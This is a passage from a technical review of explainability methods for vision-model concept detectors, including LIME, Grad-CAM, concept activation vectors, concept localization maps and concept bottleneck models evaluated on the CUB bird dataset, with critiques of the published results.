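where each name stands for 1 if the patch is visible and 0 if it is covered. The person checking the detector doesn't know this formula and sees only the scores. Three patches allow eight different copies:

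| Head | Wing | Background | Score | Closeness weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.0003 |

Covering the head never changes the score. Covering the wing always lowers it by 0.60, whether the background is visible (0.90 to 0.30) or not (0.65 to 0.05). Covering the background always lowers it by 0.25. Least squares therefore gives the head, wing and background weights of 0, 0.60 and 0.25, with a constant of 0.05. The closeness weights make no difference here because a linear surrogate fits all eight scores without error.

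The public code only approximates these numbers because it uses ridge regression, which pulls coefficients towards zero. With 1,000 random copies, the wing's weight is about 0.59. If the code used each of the eight copies only once, the same penalty would reduce the wing's weight to 0.26 and the background's to 0.09.

A checker would conclude that the detector relies mainly on the wing but also on something in the background. If a score above 0.5 counts as a detection, this one doesn't depend on the background, since the wing alone gives 0.65. In another photograph, the bars might be faint and the wing might add only 0.30. The score would then be 0.60 with the background and 0.35 without it, so the detection would depend on the tree trunk. The background's weight of 0.25 is therefore a reason to test the detector on striped birds in other surroundings.

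The default picture marks every selected patch in the same way, so the wing and the background would look equally important. If the user asked for only one patch, the picture would show the wing alone and the detector would appear sound. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) notes that LIME offers no rule for how many patches to show. It describes colouring every patch by its coefficient instead, which would show the background at a little under half the wing's strength.

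The same paper treats only the ratios between coefficients as meaningful, but their sizes are also useful for checking a detection. LIME's coefficients are in the units of the concept score. Weights of 0.006 and 0.0025 have the same ratio as 0.60 and 0.25, but the smaller pair shows that neither patch moved the score much. A LIME picture, like a Grad-CAM map divided by its own maximum, can highlight patches for a concept that the detector did not detect. LIME's list of coefficients still shows how small the effects were, which the finished Grad-CAM map does not.

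### When the score is not a sum

A real detector's output is rarely such a simple sum of the evidence. Suppose the raw score starts at −2 and increases by 6 if the wing is visible and by 2 if the background is visible, and a sigmoid then turns the score into a probability.

| Visible | Raw score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Wing and background | 6 | 0.998 |
| Wing only | 4 | 0.982 |
| Background only | 0 | 0.500 |
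| Neither | −2 | 0.119 |

If every copy counts equally, LIME gives the wing a weight of 0.68 and the background 0.20. The background's weight is an average of two effects. Covering the background lowers the probability by less than 0.02 when the wing is visible, as it is in the actual photograph, and by 0.38 when the wing is already covered. A checker who took 0.20 as the drop from removing only the background would therefore overestimate it.

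If LIME were applied to the raw scores instead, it would recover 6 and 2 exactly. Choosing between the raw score and the probability makes almost no difference to a sigmoid detector's Grad-CAM map, but it can change LIME's weights and how well the surrogate fits. The public code expects probabilities, but a user with access to the raw scores can supply those instead. Raw scores are usually better for checking what the detector responds to, because a probability near 1 leaves little room for any patch to show an effect.

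Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the image, there may be no faithful linear surrogate. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the model's scores on the masked copies and showing the result to the user. The LIME code returns this measure as R², which is 1 when the surrogate reproduces every score and near 0 when it does no better than a constant. A low R² is a good reason to ignore LIME's explanation. Even when R² is high, the surrogate describes how the detector scores half-covered photographs, and the detector may score whole ones differently.

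### LIME and Grad-CAM compared

| | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Feature maps and gradients | Scores for any image submitted |
| Work for one image | One forward pass, then a partial backward pass for each concept | 1,000 forward passes by default, shared by all concepts |
| Smallest unit of the map | A cell of the chosen layer's grid | A superpixel |
| What a high value means | Strong activation in feature maps whose average gradient favours the concept | Higher scores in copies where the patch is visible |

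LIME needs only scores, so it can explain a detector that runs on someone else's server or one that ends in a random forest, which has no gradient. But it is slow. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about 10 minutes to explain one prediction of Google's Inception network. Faster hardware has surely cut that time, but LIME still needs hundreds of times as many forward passes as Grad-CAM. The gap narrows for a model with many concepts, because the software scores the masked copies once and then fits a separate surrogate for each concept.

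LIME's map also looks sharper than Grad-CAM's, with outlines that follow the edge of the wing. Those outlines come from the segmentation, which runs before the detector scores anything, so they are the same for every detector. LIME's map actually has fewer units, with a hundred superpixels compared to the 196 cells of Grad-CAM's 14 × 14 grid. LIME does have an advantage over Grad-CAM because it changes the pixels themselves. A high weight on the branch means that covering the branch lowered the score, whereas heat on a Grad-CAM cell over the branch may come from the nearby wing if the cell's receptive field includes it.

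LIME and Grad-CAM also measure different things. LIME estimates the effect of removing regions, averaged over many masked copies that may be unlike anything in the detector's training data. Grad-CAM uses only the original photograph and weights the detector's activations by local gradients. In Sundararajan and colleagues' one-variable network, the gradient is zero at an input of 2, yet removing the input changes the output from 1 to 0.

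LIME can't distinguish two networks whose scores match on every image, even if they compute those scores differently. Grad-CAM can produce different maps for them if their feature maps differ. So when LIME marks the wing and Grad-CAM marks the background, each may be correct about what it measures. Agreement between the two methods is more reassuring, though both could still miss the same thing.

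### The founding experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME mostly on text, where words take the place of patches. They trained two simple kinds of classifier, sparse logistic regression and decision trees, to tell positive from negative reviews of books and DVDs. Each classifier could use at most 10 words for any one review, so they knew which words each prediction depended on. LIME's explanations, also limited to 10 words, recovered more than 90 per cent of those words on average, for both classifiers and both sets of reviews.

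This test does measure faithfulness, but it is an easy one. Logistic regression is a linear formula followed by a sigmoid, which is close to what LIME fits, and text, unlike an image, needs no segmentation because it is already divided into words. Recall also doesn't penalise extra words, so if a classifier used four words, a list of ten that included them would score 100 per cent. The result can't be carried over to a deep network that classifies photographs.

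In another experiment on text, a classifier distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94.0 per cent accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those posts were about atheism. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3 per cent. When the researchers removed many such words from the training posts and retrained the classifier, its accuracy fell to 88.6 per cent on the held-out posts but rose to 69.0 per cent on the web pages. As in the doctor and nurse example for Grad-CAM, the explanation suggested a fault and other evidence confirmed it.

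In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues used 20 photographs to train a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They picked the photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression on features from an early layer of Inception. On 60 further images, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

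"Why Should I Trust You?" describes an experiment in which 27 graduate students, all of whom had taken a graduate course in machine learning, saw ten predictions from a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves. Eight were correct, but the classifier mislabeled a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten images with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three evaluators judged whether each answer mentioned snow or the background.

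| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The maps clearly helped these students name the fault, but the researchers had built the model to fail in a visible way. Snow is a large, pale area that is easy to name, it lies well away from the animal, and the ten images included both kinds of error. Nearly half of the students had suspected the snow before they saw a map. No comparison group looked at the images a second time without maps, so some of the change may have come from the second look. The students also didn't judge a sound classifier. If the maps would have lowered their trust in that too, the drop in trust would not help to tell good models from bad ones.

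### Cues that patches cannot separate

LIME could reveal a model's reliance on snow because masking can hide the snow and leave the animal visible. Ribeiro and colleagues also describe a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". Hiding and showing patches cannot explain this model, because the tint covers the whole photograph. For example, the model's score might be the fraction of the photograph that is brown. If LIME then divides the photograph into a hundred equal patches and fills the hidden ones with grey, every patch gets a weight of 0.01, but the software still outlines five of them.

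The current default, which fills each covered patch with its average colour, makes this case worse. The average colour of a sepia patch is sepia, so covering it leaves the tint in place and hardly changes the score. The five outlined patches are then whichever ones happened to get the highest weights, though a person looking for a reason would probably still find one in them.

Many concepts, including lighting, overall colour and image quality, are more like the sepia tint than the snow. Two cues in the same place cause a similar problem. LIME gives the wing a high weight whether a detector responds to the bars on it or to the wing's outline, so the map looks the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires editing the photograph to remove the bars but keep the outline, then checking whether the score falls.

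## Concept classifiers attached to a trained network

A network trained to name bird species has no output for "striped wing", so Grad-CAM and LIME have no score for that concept to explain. Researchers can add one without retraining the network by training a small classifier on its activations. Grad-CAM and LIME can then explain the classifier's score as they would any other output.

### Training the classifier

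Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, describe the standard procedure. The user picks a layer and collects two sets of images, one with the concept and one without (200 in each set, in most of their own experiments). The network, whose own weights stay fixed, turns every image into a list of activations h. Training a linear classifier then means finding weights w and a bias b such that

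w · h + b > 0

for the images with the concept, and w · h + b < 0 for the others. The sum w · h + b is the concept score. The list of weights w is the concept activation vector, and it points in the direction in which the score rises fastest.

A linear classifier may be unable to separate examples of a concept from other examples. The network was not trained on labels for the concept, so nothing in its training pushed striped and plain animals to opposite sides of a flat boundary. In Crabbé and van der Schaar's example, a network could separate tigers, zebras, lions and cows perfectly while placing tigers and zebras at opposite corners of a square, with lions and cows at the other two. No straight line would have both striped animals on one side and both plain ones on the other. Allowing curved boundaries made their concept classifiers substantially more accurate on held-out data, especially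 in the deeper layers, which are usually the ones chosen for Grad-CAM heatmaps.

They also used the attribution method of Sundararajan and colleagues to compute maps for the concept scores and for the class on the same inputs. The correlation between the two kinds of map stayed below 0.25 in absolute value for handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and bird photographs, so the maps are not interchangeable.

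How the classifier reads the layer affects the Grad-CAM map. If it has a separate weight for every cell of every feature map, its score is

y = b + Σₖ Σᵢⱼ wₖ(i, j) Aₖ(i, j)

and the gradient at each cell is simply that cell's weight. Grad-CAM averages these weights over the grid. Suppose most striped birds in the training set sat on the left of the picture, and the classifier learned a weight of +1 for stripes in the left half and −1 for stripes in the right half. The average is zero. If no other feature map matters, the heatmap is blank however high the score. Multiplying each activation by its own weight would show the real contributions.

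A classifier trained on average-pooled feature maps avoids this, because it has the same weight in every cell and its Grad-CAM map before the ReLU is exact over the cells of the layer. It may also be a better detector, since Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that translation-invariant classifiers, which respond to a feature the same way wherever it occurs, consistently captured the intended concept better.

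### Concept Localization Maps

*Explaining AI-based Decision Support Systems using Concept Localization Maps* (Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues, 2020) introduces two ways to draw a map for a linear concept classifier, one based on gradients and the other on covering parts of the image.

The gradient version keeps only the activations whose classifier weights are largest in absolute value, with the 90th percentile as the cut-off. It then makes 15 noisy copies of the image and computes the gradients of those activations with respect to each pixel in each copy. One variant, SG-SQ, averages the squares of these gradients over the copies, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance. Both use gradients at the pixels, so Grad-CAM's coarse grid doesn't limit them. But squares and variances are never negative, so a pixel that lowers the concept score can look the same as one that raises it. The published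 formulas also use the classifier's weights only to select activations, so the map reflects the gradients of those activations rather than the gradient of the concept score.

The perturbation version blacks out a 30-by-30-pixel square, records how the concept score changes, and moves the square 10 pixels at a time until it has scanned the image. This takes 400 positions on a photograph 224 pixels wide.

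The perturbation version hides one square at a time and leaves the rest of the picture in place, whereas LIME hides about half of the patches at once. Each value is therefore the effect of removing that region from the actual picture. The method needs no segmentation and no surrogate model, but it can miss evidence that occurs twice. If a detector outputs 1 whenever at least one of two striped wings is visible, covering either wing alone doesn't change the output, so the map stays blank. LIME would give each wing a weight of 0.5 if all altered copies of the picture counted equally.

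### Drawings with known positions

Lucieri and colleagues generated a dataset of drawings, the Simple Concept DataBase, to test the maps against known positions. Each image has a large shape on a black background, which represents a skin lesion. Smaller, semi-transparent shapes inside it represent the signs of disease and can overlap. Ten kinds of small shape serve as concepts, and combinations of them determine the class. For example, a hexagon with a star means class 1, and a tripod with a star means class 2. Crosses and lines do not affect the class. The researchers trained three networks on 4,800 images to tell the classes apart and set aside another 6,000 images for the concept classifiers.

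A map's recall is the share of the shape's mask covered by the pixels above the map's 98th percentile, which are the top 2 per cent of the image. The best average recall over the ten concepts was 68 per cent for the perturbation version, 38 per cent for SG-SQ and 36 per cent for VarGrad. With the perturbation version, recall exceeded 80 per cent for most of the concepts that matter for the class. Marking 2 per cent of the pixels at random would give a recall of about 2 per cent, so even the gradient maps did far better than chance. But the gradient maps also often highlighted the wrong small shapes, and for some concepts they failed on almost every image.

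The best IoU was only 26 per cent. Lucieri and colleagues call IoU an imperfect measure here, because the gradient maps are sparse and the perturbation maps are coarse. The scoring method also lowers the IoU. Each mask is the smallest circle around a shape, and an equilateral triangle fills 41 per cent of such a circle, so a map that marked exactly the triangle would have an IoU of 41 per cent. The marked region also covers 2 per cent of the image whatever the size of the shape, so if the mask covers 1 per cent, the IoU can't exceed 50 per cent.

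### What the masks can test

The masks test faithfulness as well as localisation only if the hexagon detector is known to use the hexagon, and there are reasons to doubt that it always does. The networks learned only to tell two classes apart, and the class rules make certain shapes occur together, so a classifier for "tripod" could do fairly well by recognising class 2. A faithful map might then mark a nearby star or pentagon rather than the tripod, which would lower its recall.

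The averages also include images on which the concept classifier was wrong. Average concept accuracy was 85.7 per cent in VGG16, 81.1 per cent in ResNet50 and 72.8 per cent in SE-ResNeXt-50, the most complex of the three networks. Yet localisation was best in SE-ResNeXt-50. Lucieri and colleagues conclude that more complex networks represent the concepts better, but the accuracy figures are evidence against this, unless the columns of their table are in the wrong order.

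The gap between 68 and 38 per cent is more informative than either number alone, because both versions explained the same detectors on the same images. The perturbation map also tests the detector. If covering the hexagon changes the "hexagon" score more than covering anything else, the detector probably uses the hexagon, and a gradient map that marks something else is probably wrong. However, a black square could change the score for other reasons, such as cutting a hole in the large shape.

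A stricter test is easy when a program generates the drawings. One could redraw each image without the hexagon, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the "hexagon" score falls, then repeat this for each of the other shapes. In images where only removing the hexagon lowers the score, the hexagon's mask would also be a fair standard for faithfulness.

### The same maps on faces

The drawings imitate skin lesions, but the only real images in the study are faces. Lucieri and colleagues trained SE-ResNeXt-50 to classify CelebA photographs as male or female, and it reached 98.6 per cent accuracy. They then attached classifiers for attributes such as lipstick and baldness. CelebA has no masks for these attributes, so they judged the maps by eye.

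The perturbation maps for "lipstick" fell on the lips, while the gradient maps often included the cheeks. The maps for "sideburns" marked beards in general, never sideburns specifically, and the maps for "goatee" and "mustache" rarely distinguished the two. All the facial-hair classifiers were more than 80 per cent accurate, so accuracy alone would not have given a reason to doubt them. The researchers think that the network learned facial hair in general because the style of a beard doesn't help to tell men from women. This explanation is sensible, and photographs of men with sideburns but no beard could have tested it.

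The researchers blamed the maps for one poor result and the detector for another. For "bald", the perturbation maps were almost perfect and the gradient maps consistently missed, which they treated as a failure of the gradient maps. When the maps for "hat" were poor, they took this as proof that the network had struggled to learn hats. Trusting the perturbation maps more is reasonable, since they had done better on the drawings, but a poor map doesn't prove that the detector is poor. Even the good maps for "bald" could be explained another way. A black square on a bare forehead may look like dark hair or a hat, so the score may fall because of what the square adds rather than what it covers.

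### Applying the detector at every position

A linear detector can also produce a map without Grad-CAM, LIME or any other explanation method. Applying the same weights to each cell's activations separately gives a grid of scores. Net2Vec, a method Schwalbe describes, does this with a 1 × 1 convolution, a filter that covers one cell at a time. It learns from outlines of the concept. Schwalbe notes that localising a concept from whole-image labels alone is hard.

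Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026), in *Why Fake?*, applied concept detectors at each position inside a network that recognises deepfakes, which here are manipulated images of faces. They didn't choose the concepts beforehand. An algorithm found 16 directions in the activations of one layer, each with its own threshold b, and the researchers named them afterwards by looking at examples and measuring their overlap with parts of the face. A concept counts as present in a cell if

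w · x − b > 0

where x is the list of activations in that cell. The cells that pass make up the presence map.

A presence map shows where a detector responds, but that response may not affect whether the network classifies the face as real or fake. Vanian and colleagues therefore also drew contribution maps. They took the difference between the network's class score and its score for an artificial baseline, in which every concept is exactly at its threshold, and divided it among concepts and cells.

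The results include both kinds of mismatch between a concept's presence in the images and the network's sensitivity to it. The concept the researchers named "background" was present in every image, but the network's sensitivity to it was only −0.13 for "real" and 0.03 for "fake", while the strongest concepts reached 0.99. The network's sensitivity to another concept was 0.98 for "real", but that concept was absent from every image, so the researchers couldn't name it.

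To test whether the network uses the concepts, the researchers took the concept values from one image, inserted them into the activations of another, and ran the rest of the network. The prediction matched that of the image supplying the concepts in 87.34 per cent of cases. They also corrected 99.8 per cent of misclassified images by adding or removing selected concepts. The transfer result is good evidence that the 16 directions together capture much of the information the network uses. The corrections are weaker evidence, because a large enough change along several influential directions will often flip a binary prediction. Neither experiment tests whether an individual map marks the right cells.

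Position-by-position maps simplify one part of the problem because the scores in the grid are the detector's own outputs. If a map misses the wing, the detector itself is responding in the wrong place. Overlap with masks therefore measures the detector, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose using segmentation scores this way, along with robustness to altered images. The size of the receptive field still blurs the result. Training on outlines can also teach a detector to respond over the wing without teaching it to use the stripes.

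### Splitting a class decision into concepts

In *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues explained a class using concept detectors applied at each position. They trained classifiers for 660 concepts on the cells of a network's last convolutional layer, using images with outlined objects and parts. They took a concept direction q from each classifier and scaled it to length 1.

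A class such as "living room" has a direction too, namely the weights w that the network's last layer applies to the pooled activations a. The method writes this direction as a sum of concept directions and a residual r:

w = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + sₙqₙ + r

A greedy algorithm adds one concept at a time, always the one that leaves the smallest residual. It allows only positive coefficients s, because "less sofa" is harder to interpret than "more wall". Multiplying both sides by a and adding the bias b splits the class score:

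w · a + b = s₁q₁ · a + … + sₙqₙ · a + r · a + b

Since a is an average over the grid, each concept's term is the average of a heatmap whose value in cell (i, j) is sq · A(i, j), where A(i, j) is the list of activations in that cell. The concept heatmaps and the residual's heatmap add up to the ordinary class activation map. For networks with more layers after the last feature maps, the method replaces w with Grad-CAM's averaged gradients. These gradients differ from image to image, so the list of concepts does too.

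For one photograph that a network classified as "topiary garden", hedge contributed 21 per cent of the score, palm 8, tail 7 and sheep 5, and the residual 46. Tail and sheep might reflect hedges cut into animal shapes, or the labels might fit badly. In another example, VGG16 correctly recognised a crosswalk, with "airplane" among the main contributions. Zhou and colleagues treat this as evidence that the network may be right for the wrong reasons. However, the contribution leaves out the airplane classifier's bias term, so it can be positive, and the heatmap can show activity along the airplane direction, even where that classifier would not detect an airplane.

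The split also depends on which concepts are available. If two concepts have nearly the same direction, the algorithm may give one a large share and the other nothing. Much of the score is not assigned to any concept. This residual averaged 65.9 per cent for scene classification with ResNet50.

In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues then showed crowd workers two explanations of the same prediction by the same network and asked them to rate which was more reasonable. They collected 200 ratings for each pairing of methods on each network. On average, the workers preferred the decomposition to class activation maps, to Grad-CAM and to heatmaps of single labelled units. These ratings measure how convincing the explanations are, not how faithful they are to the network. One worker, for example, preferred the decomposition because it "Explains more items that are usually in a locker room", a reason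 based on what locker rooms contain rather than on how the network made its prediction.

The other experiment kept the method fixed and compared two networks that had made the same prediction for the same image. With the decomposition, workers rated ResNet50 as more trustworthy than AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet18. They rated it about equal to a mirrored copy of itself, which suggests they weren't seeing differences where none existed. The decomposition did better than class activation maps and about as well as, or marginally better than, Grad-CAM. Naming the concepts therefore made explanations more appealing but didn't help people much to tell a better network from a worse one.

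### Joining LIME to a concept vector

Shukla, Bharati and Turk, in *CAVLI*, combine LIME with a concept activation vector to estimate how far one decision depends on a concept, for example whether "zebra" depends on "stripes". They cut the image into superpixels, make randomly masked copies as LIME does, and compute two numbers for each copy. One is the class score. The other is the class's sensitivity to the concept, the gradient along the concept vector that TCAV also uses. Fitting a linear model to each set of numbers gives every patch a decision weight and a concept weight. The concept dependency score is then

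correlation between the two sets of weights × sensitivity on the original image

A high score means that the decision and the sensitivity depend on the same patches, and that a step towards the concept would raise the class score.

Shukla and colleagues present the concept weights as a heatmap of the regions that the model associates with the concept. A user could easily mistake it for a map of the concept score, but it shows which patches change the class's sensitivity to the concept. The distinction matters in the last hidden layer, where they ran their ImageNet experiments. If only a linear layer follows, the sensitivity of a raw class score is the same for every masked copy, so there is nothing to map. The sensitivity of a softmax probability does vary. For class k it equals

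pₖ · (wₖ · v − Σⱼ pⱼ wⱼ · v)

where v is the concept vector and wⱼ the weights of class j. Because the class probability pₖ is itself a factor, the concept map can resemble the decision map for reasons that have little to do with the concept.

The results for zebras are hard to interpret. Each entry is an average over images of the class.

| Network | Dependency on stripes | Dependency on grassland | TCAV for stripes | TCAV for grassland |
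|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| InceptionNet | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

Shukla and colleagues write that stripes scored highest in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 and that grassland mattered more in InceptionNet, but their figures show the reverse. They also take agreement with TCAV as support for the new score, but in these figures the two measures agree about which concept matters more in only one of the three networks.

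In the doctoral thesis *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, which includes CAVLI, Shukla (2025) acknowledges that overlap shows association, not causation. If skin colour and a smile occupy the same part of a face, both can get high dependency scores for a decision even though only one of them affects it.

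## Bird-part concepts in concept bottleneck models

Since 2021, researchers have disputed whether the "leg colour" detector in a concept bottleneck model uses the bird's leg. The model learns its concept detectors from concept labels during training, which might make the detector more likely to use the leg than a classifier attached to a finished network. Most of the evidence comes from one collection of bird photographs, and the answer depends heavily on how that collection's concept labels were made.

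### The photographs and their labels

The CUB collection contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) describe it in a technical report, *CUB 200 2011*. They took 312 yes-or-no attributes from an online tool for identifying birds and arranged them in 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options. Annotators labelled the attributes separately for each image. They also marked the position and visibility of 15 body parts. The recorded position is the median of five people's answers, so CUB gives a point for each part but no outline.

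Each of these labels came from a single crowdworker with no expertise in birds, and some workers called a belly red where others called it rufous. Before training, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the majority label and kept only the 112 attributes present in at least 10 species. The new labels describe species rather than individual images, so a photograph in which grass hides the legs still has a label for leg colour, and male and female mallards have the same labels although they look different. Koh and colleagues did not use the visibility marks in training.

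Each of the 200 species has a single list of concept labels, so any cue that identifies the species is enough to predict the labels for all 112 concepts. The labels therefore don't favour a leg-colour detector that uses the leg over one that recognises the species from another cue.

Caltech also warns that some of the photographs appear in ImageNet. Koh and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, so its pretraining data may have included some of the test photographs.

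### Three ways to train the model

Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train the model's first part, which predicts the concepts, and its second part, which predicts the species:

| Training | How the second part learns | Species error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | From the true concept labels | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | From the trained first part's predictions | 24.3% | 3.4% |
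| Joint | Together with the first part | 19.9% | 3.1% |

Independent and sequential training use the same first part, so a saliency map for a concept score is the same in both. Joint training minimises

species loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses)

where λ sets how much the concepts count. For the birds, Koh and colleagues used λ = 0.01.

The concept errors are low, but most labels are "absent". Koh and colleagues put the average ratio of present to absent labels at about 1 to 9, so a detector that always predicted "absent" would be wrong only about 10 per cent of the time.

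In joint training, the species loss can also make a concept score carry information unrelated to the concept. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, using models that grade arthritis from knee X-rays. They compared models that had only one concept in the bottleneck with a predictor that received the true value of that concept. Across ten concepts, the predictor's error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, while the jointly trained models' errors ranged from 0.44 to 0.50, so the single concept score must have carried extra information about the grade. With independent training, the errors were close to those of the predictor.

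### Maps that cover the whole bird

Margeloiu and colleagues then used three methods to draw saliency maps for concept scores on the bird photographs. The first was the plain gradient of the score with respect to each pixel. The second, SmoothGrad, averages that gradient over noisy copies of the image. The third, Integrated Gradients, averages each pixel's gradient over a series of images that change gradually from a baseline into the photograph, then multiplies the average by the pixel's total change.

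The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird for both the jointly and the independently trained model. For "leg colour", none of the three methods marked the leg in either model. The photographs came from the training set, and both models had predicted the concept correctly.

Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that the concepts do not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. A few example images, with no measure of localisation, are not enough to support that conclusion. They also suspect that existing saliency methods may be unsuitable for concept bottleneck models. If so, the maps could be wrong and the detector might use the leg after all.

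In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023) mapped individual concept outputs with another method, layer-wise relevance propagation. It passes a concept's score back through the network, dividing it at each layer among the units that contributed to it and keeping the total the same. They trained four models based on VGG-16, covering all three ways of training, with concept accuracies between 94.9 and 96.9 per cent. In all four, the highlighting generally spread over the bird, and the eye stood out most often. Concepts with similar scores often had similar maps. In one photograph, the maps for "brown crown" and "pointed wings" looked much the same.

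CUB marks each part with a point, not an outline, so Furby and colleagues measured the distance from that point to the brightest point of each map. With layer-wise relevance propagation, the distance averaged about 100 pixels in images 299 pixels wide. It was about the same with the plain gradient and, for most parts, about a third greater with Integrated Gradients. If the parts were spread evenly over the image, always choosing the centre would give an average distance of 114 pixels. Birds are usually near the middle of a photograph, so the actual average would probably be shorter. The brightest point may therefore be no better a guide to the part than the centre of the image.

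One map for "dagger-shaped bill" seemed to mark the right place, but Furby and colleagues point out that other concepts in the same photograph drew on the same features, so this map alone would have been misleading. Comparing the maps for several concepts on one image is an easy way to catch this.

The models also correctly predicted "bill shorter than head" for a photograph of a Le Conte's sparrow in which the bill was not visible. This is stronger evidence than the maps, because the models could not have used a bill that wasn't visible. The models learned to do this from the labels, since every Le Conte's sparrow has the same bill label whether or not its bill is visible.

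### Covering the part

Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, edited the bill out of a bird photograph and ran their concept models again. The models still predicted the bill's colour, length and shape with high confidence. With the whole head removed, they still predicted two of the three with high confidence. The test used only one photograph, but it doesn't require a saliency map.

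In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on a larger scale. For each concept, they covered its own body part in black (the tail for "tail colour", for example) and recorded how much the concept score changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then covered unrelated parts and recorded the change again. If a detector relies on the right part, its score should change much more when that part is covered.

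They ran the same test on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, where the concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons. They also tested two newer designs. Concept embedding models represent each concept by a list of numbers rather than a single number, and probabilistic concept bottleneck models also represent uncertainty about the concept.

| Images | Model | Change when its own region is covered | Change when an unrelated region is covered |
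|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Standard bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds | Concept embedding | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Birds | Probabilistic | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Everyday scenes | Standard bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Everyday scenes | Concept embedding | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Everyday scenes | Probabilistic | 0.024 | 0.008 |

For the standard bird model, covering the part named by a concept had almost the same effect on the concept's score as covering an unrelated part. Raman and colleagues changed the photograph and read the score directly, so this result supports the criticism that the detectors don't respond specifically to the parts they name, without relying on any saliency method.

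Part of each change may have come from the black patch looking unnatural, but either way the average detector doesn't depend much on its own part. If the change of 0.107 from covering unrelated parts reflects real use of those parts, the detectors rely on the wrong regions. If it comes only from the black patch, covering the right part added just 0.006 to the patch's effect. Using average values instead of black gave similar results.

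A better objection to the averages is that most concepts are absent from any one bird, and a score already near zero can fall only slightly when a patch covers the part. This could make both changes small and hide a difference between them. A further test partly answers this objection. Raman and colleagues looked only at predictions of tail colour and tail shape with at least 75 per cent confidence, and even large patches over the tail changed them little.

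The test doesn't show which other feature a detector uses, and an average can hide individual detectors that do use the right part. The test also gives little reason to think that the newer designs, which Raman and colleagues suggest as a possible remedy, solve the problem on birds. On CUB, the scores from these designs hardly changed whichever part was covered.

Raman and colleagues also searched for the changes outside a concept's region that would alter its score the most. They used simple drawings in which each position held either a triangle or a square, chosen independently, so no shape could be predicted from the others. All the detectors reached perfect accuracy, yet changes outside the right position could shift the score by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in the deepest networks. This shows that changes outside the region can make a detector's score wrong. It is weaker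 evidence about what the detectors use on ordinary images, because the search was for the worst possible change.

### Concepts that always occur together

Heidemann and colleagues attribute the problem to correlations between concepts in the training data. If blue foreheads and blue crowns always occur together, the two concepts have identical labels, and a detector for either can use the forehead, the crown or both with the same training error. Blue forehead and blue crown are among the most strongly correlated pairs in CUB.

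For every pair of concepts, Heidemann and colleagues compared accuracy on photographs where both or neither were present with accuracy where only one was present. For strongly correlated pairs, accuracy was lower when only one was present, as one would expect if the detectors used one concept as a stand-in for the other.

To vary the correlation between concepts, the researchers generated images of 3D shapes. Each image contained two to four shapes, and the six kinds of shape served as the concepts. The researchers made a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball with flat faces) occur together more and more often, then tested the detectors on images where the two were uncorrelated. The torus detector stayed accurate, but the icosphere detector began to fail at a correlation of about 0.9, or at a lower correlation with less training data. When the two shapes always occurred together, the torus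 detector was 99.5 per cent accurate and the icosphere detector 43.1 per cent. With other pairs, such as cube and sphere, both detectors became less accurate.

At a correlation of 0.89 and with half the training data, accuracy on test images with the same correlation did not reveal the fault, but removing the icosphere and checking whether the detector still reported it did. The researchers could do this for the whole test set because a program generated the images.

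At a correlation of 0.94, giving more weight to training images that contained only one of the two shapes raised the accuracy of the icosphere detector from 71.9 to 80.6 per cent. This remedy needs some images in which the two concepts occur separately, and it is harder to apply when many concepts are correlated at once, as in CUB.

Raman and colleagues give a theorem about how well a detector can do without using its own concept at all. Suppose s other concept values each predict the concept correctly with a probability of at least 1 − α, and each of those values occurs in at least a share β of the images. If the model already knows those other concepts, some detector can use them alone and have an error of at most

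α + (1 − β)^s

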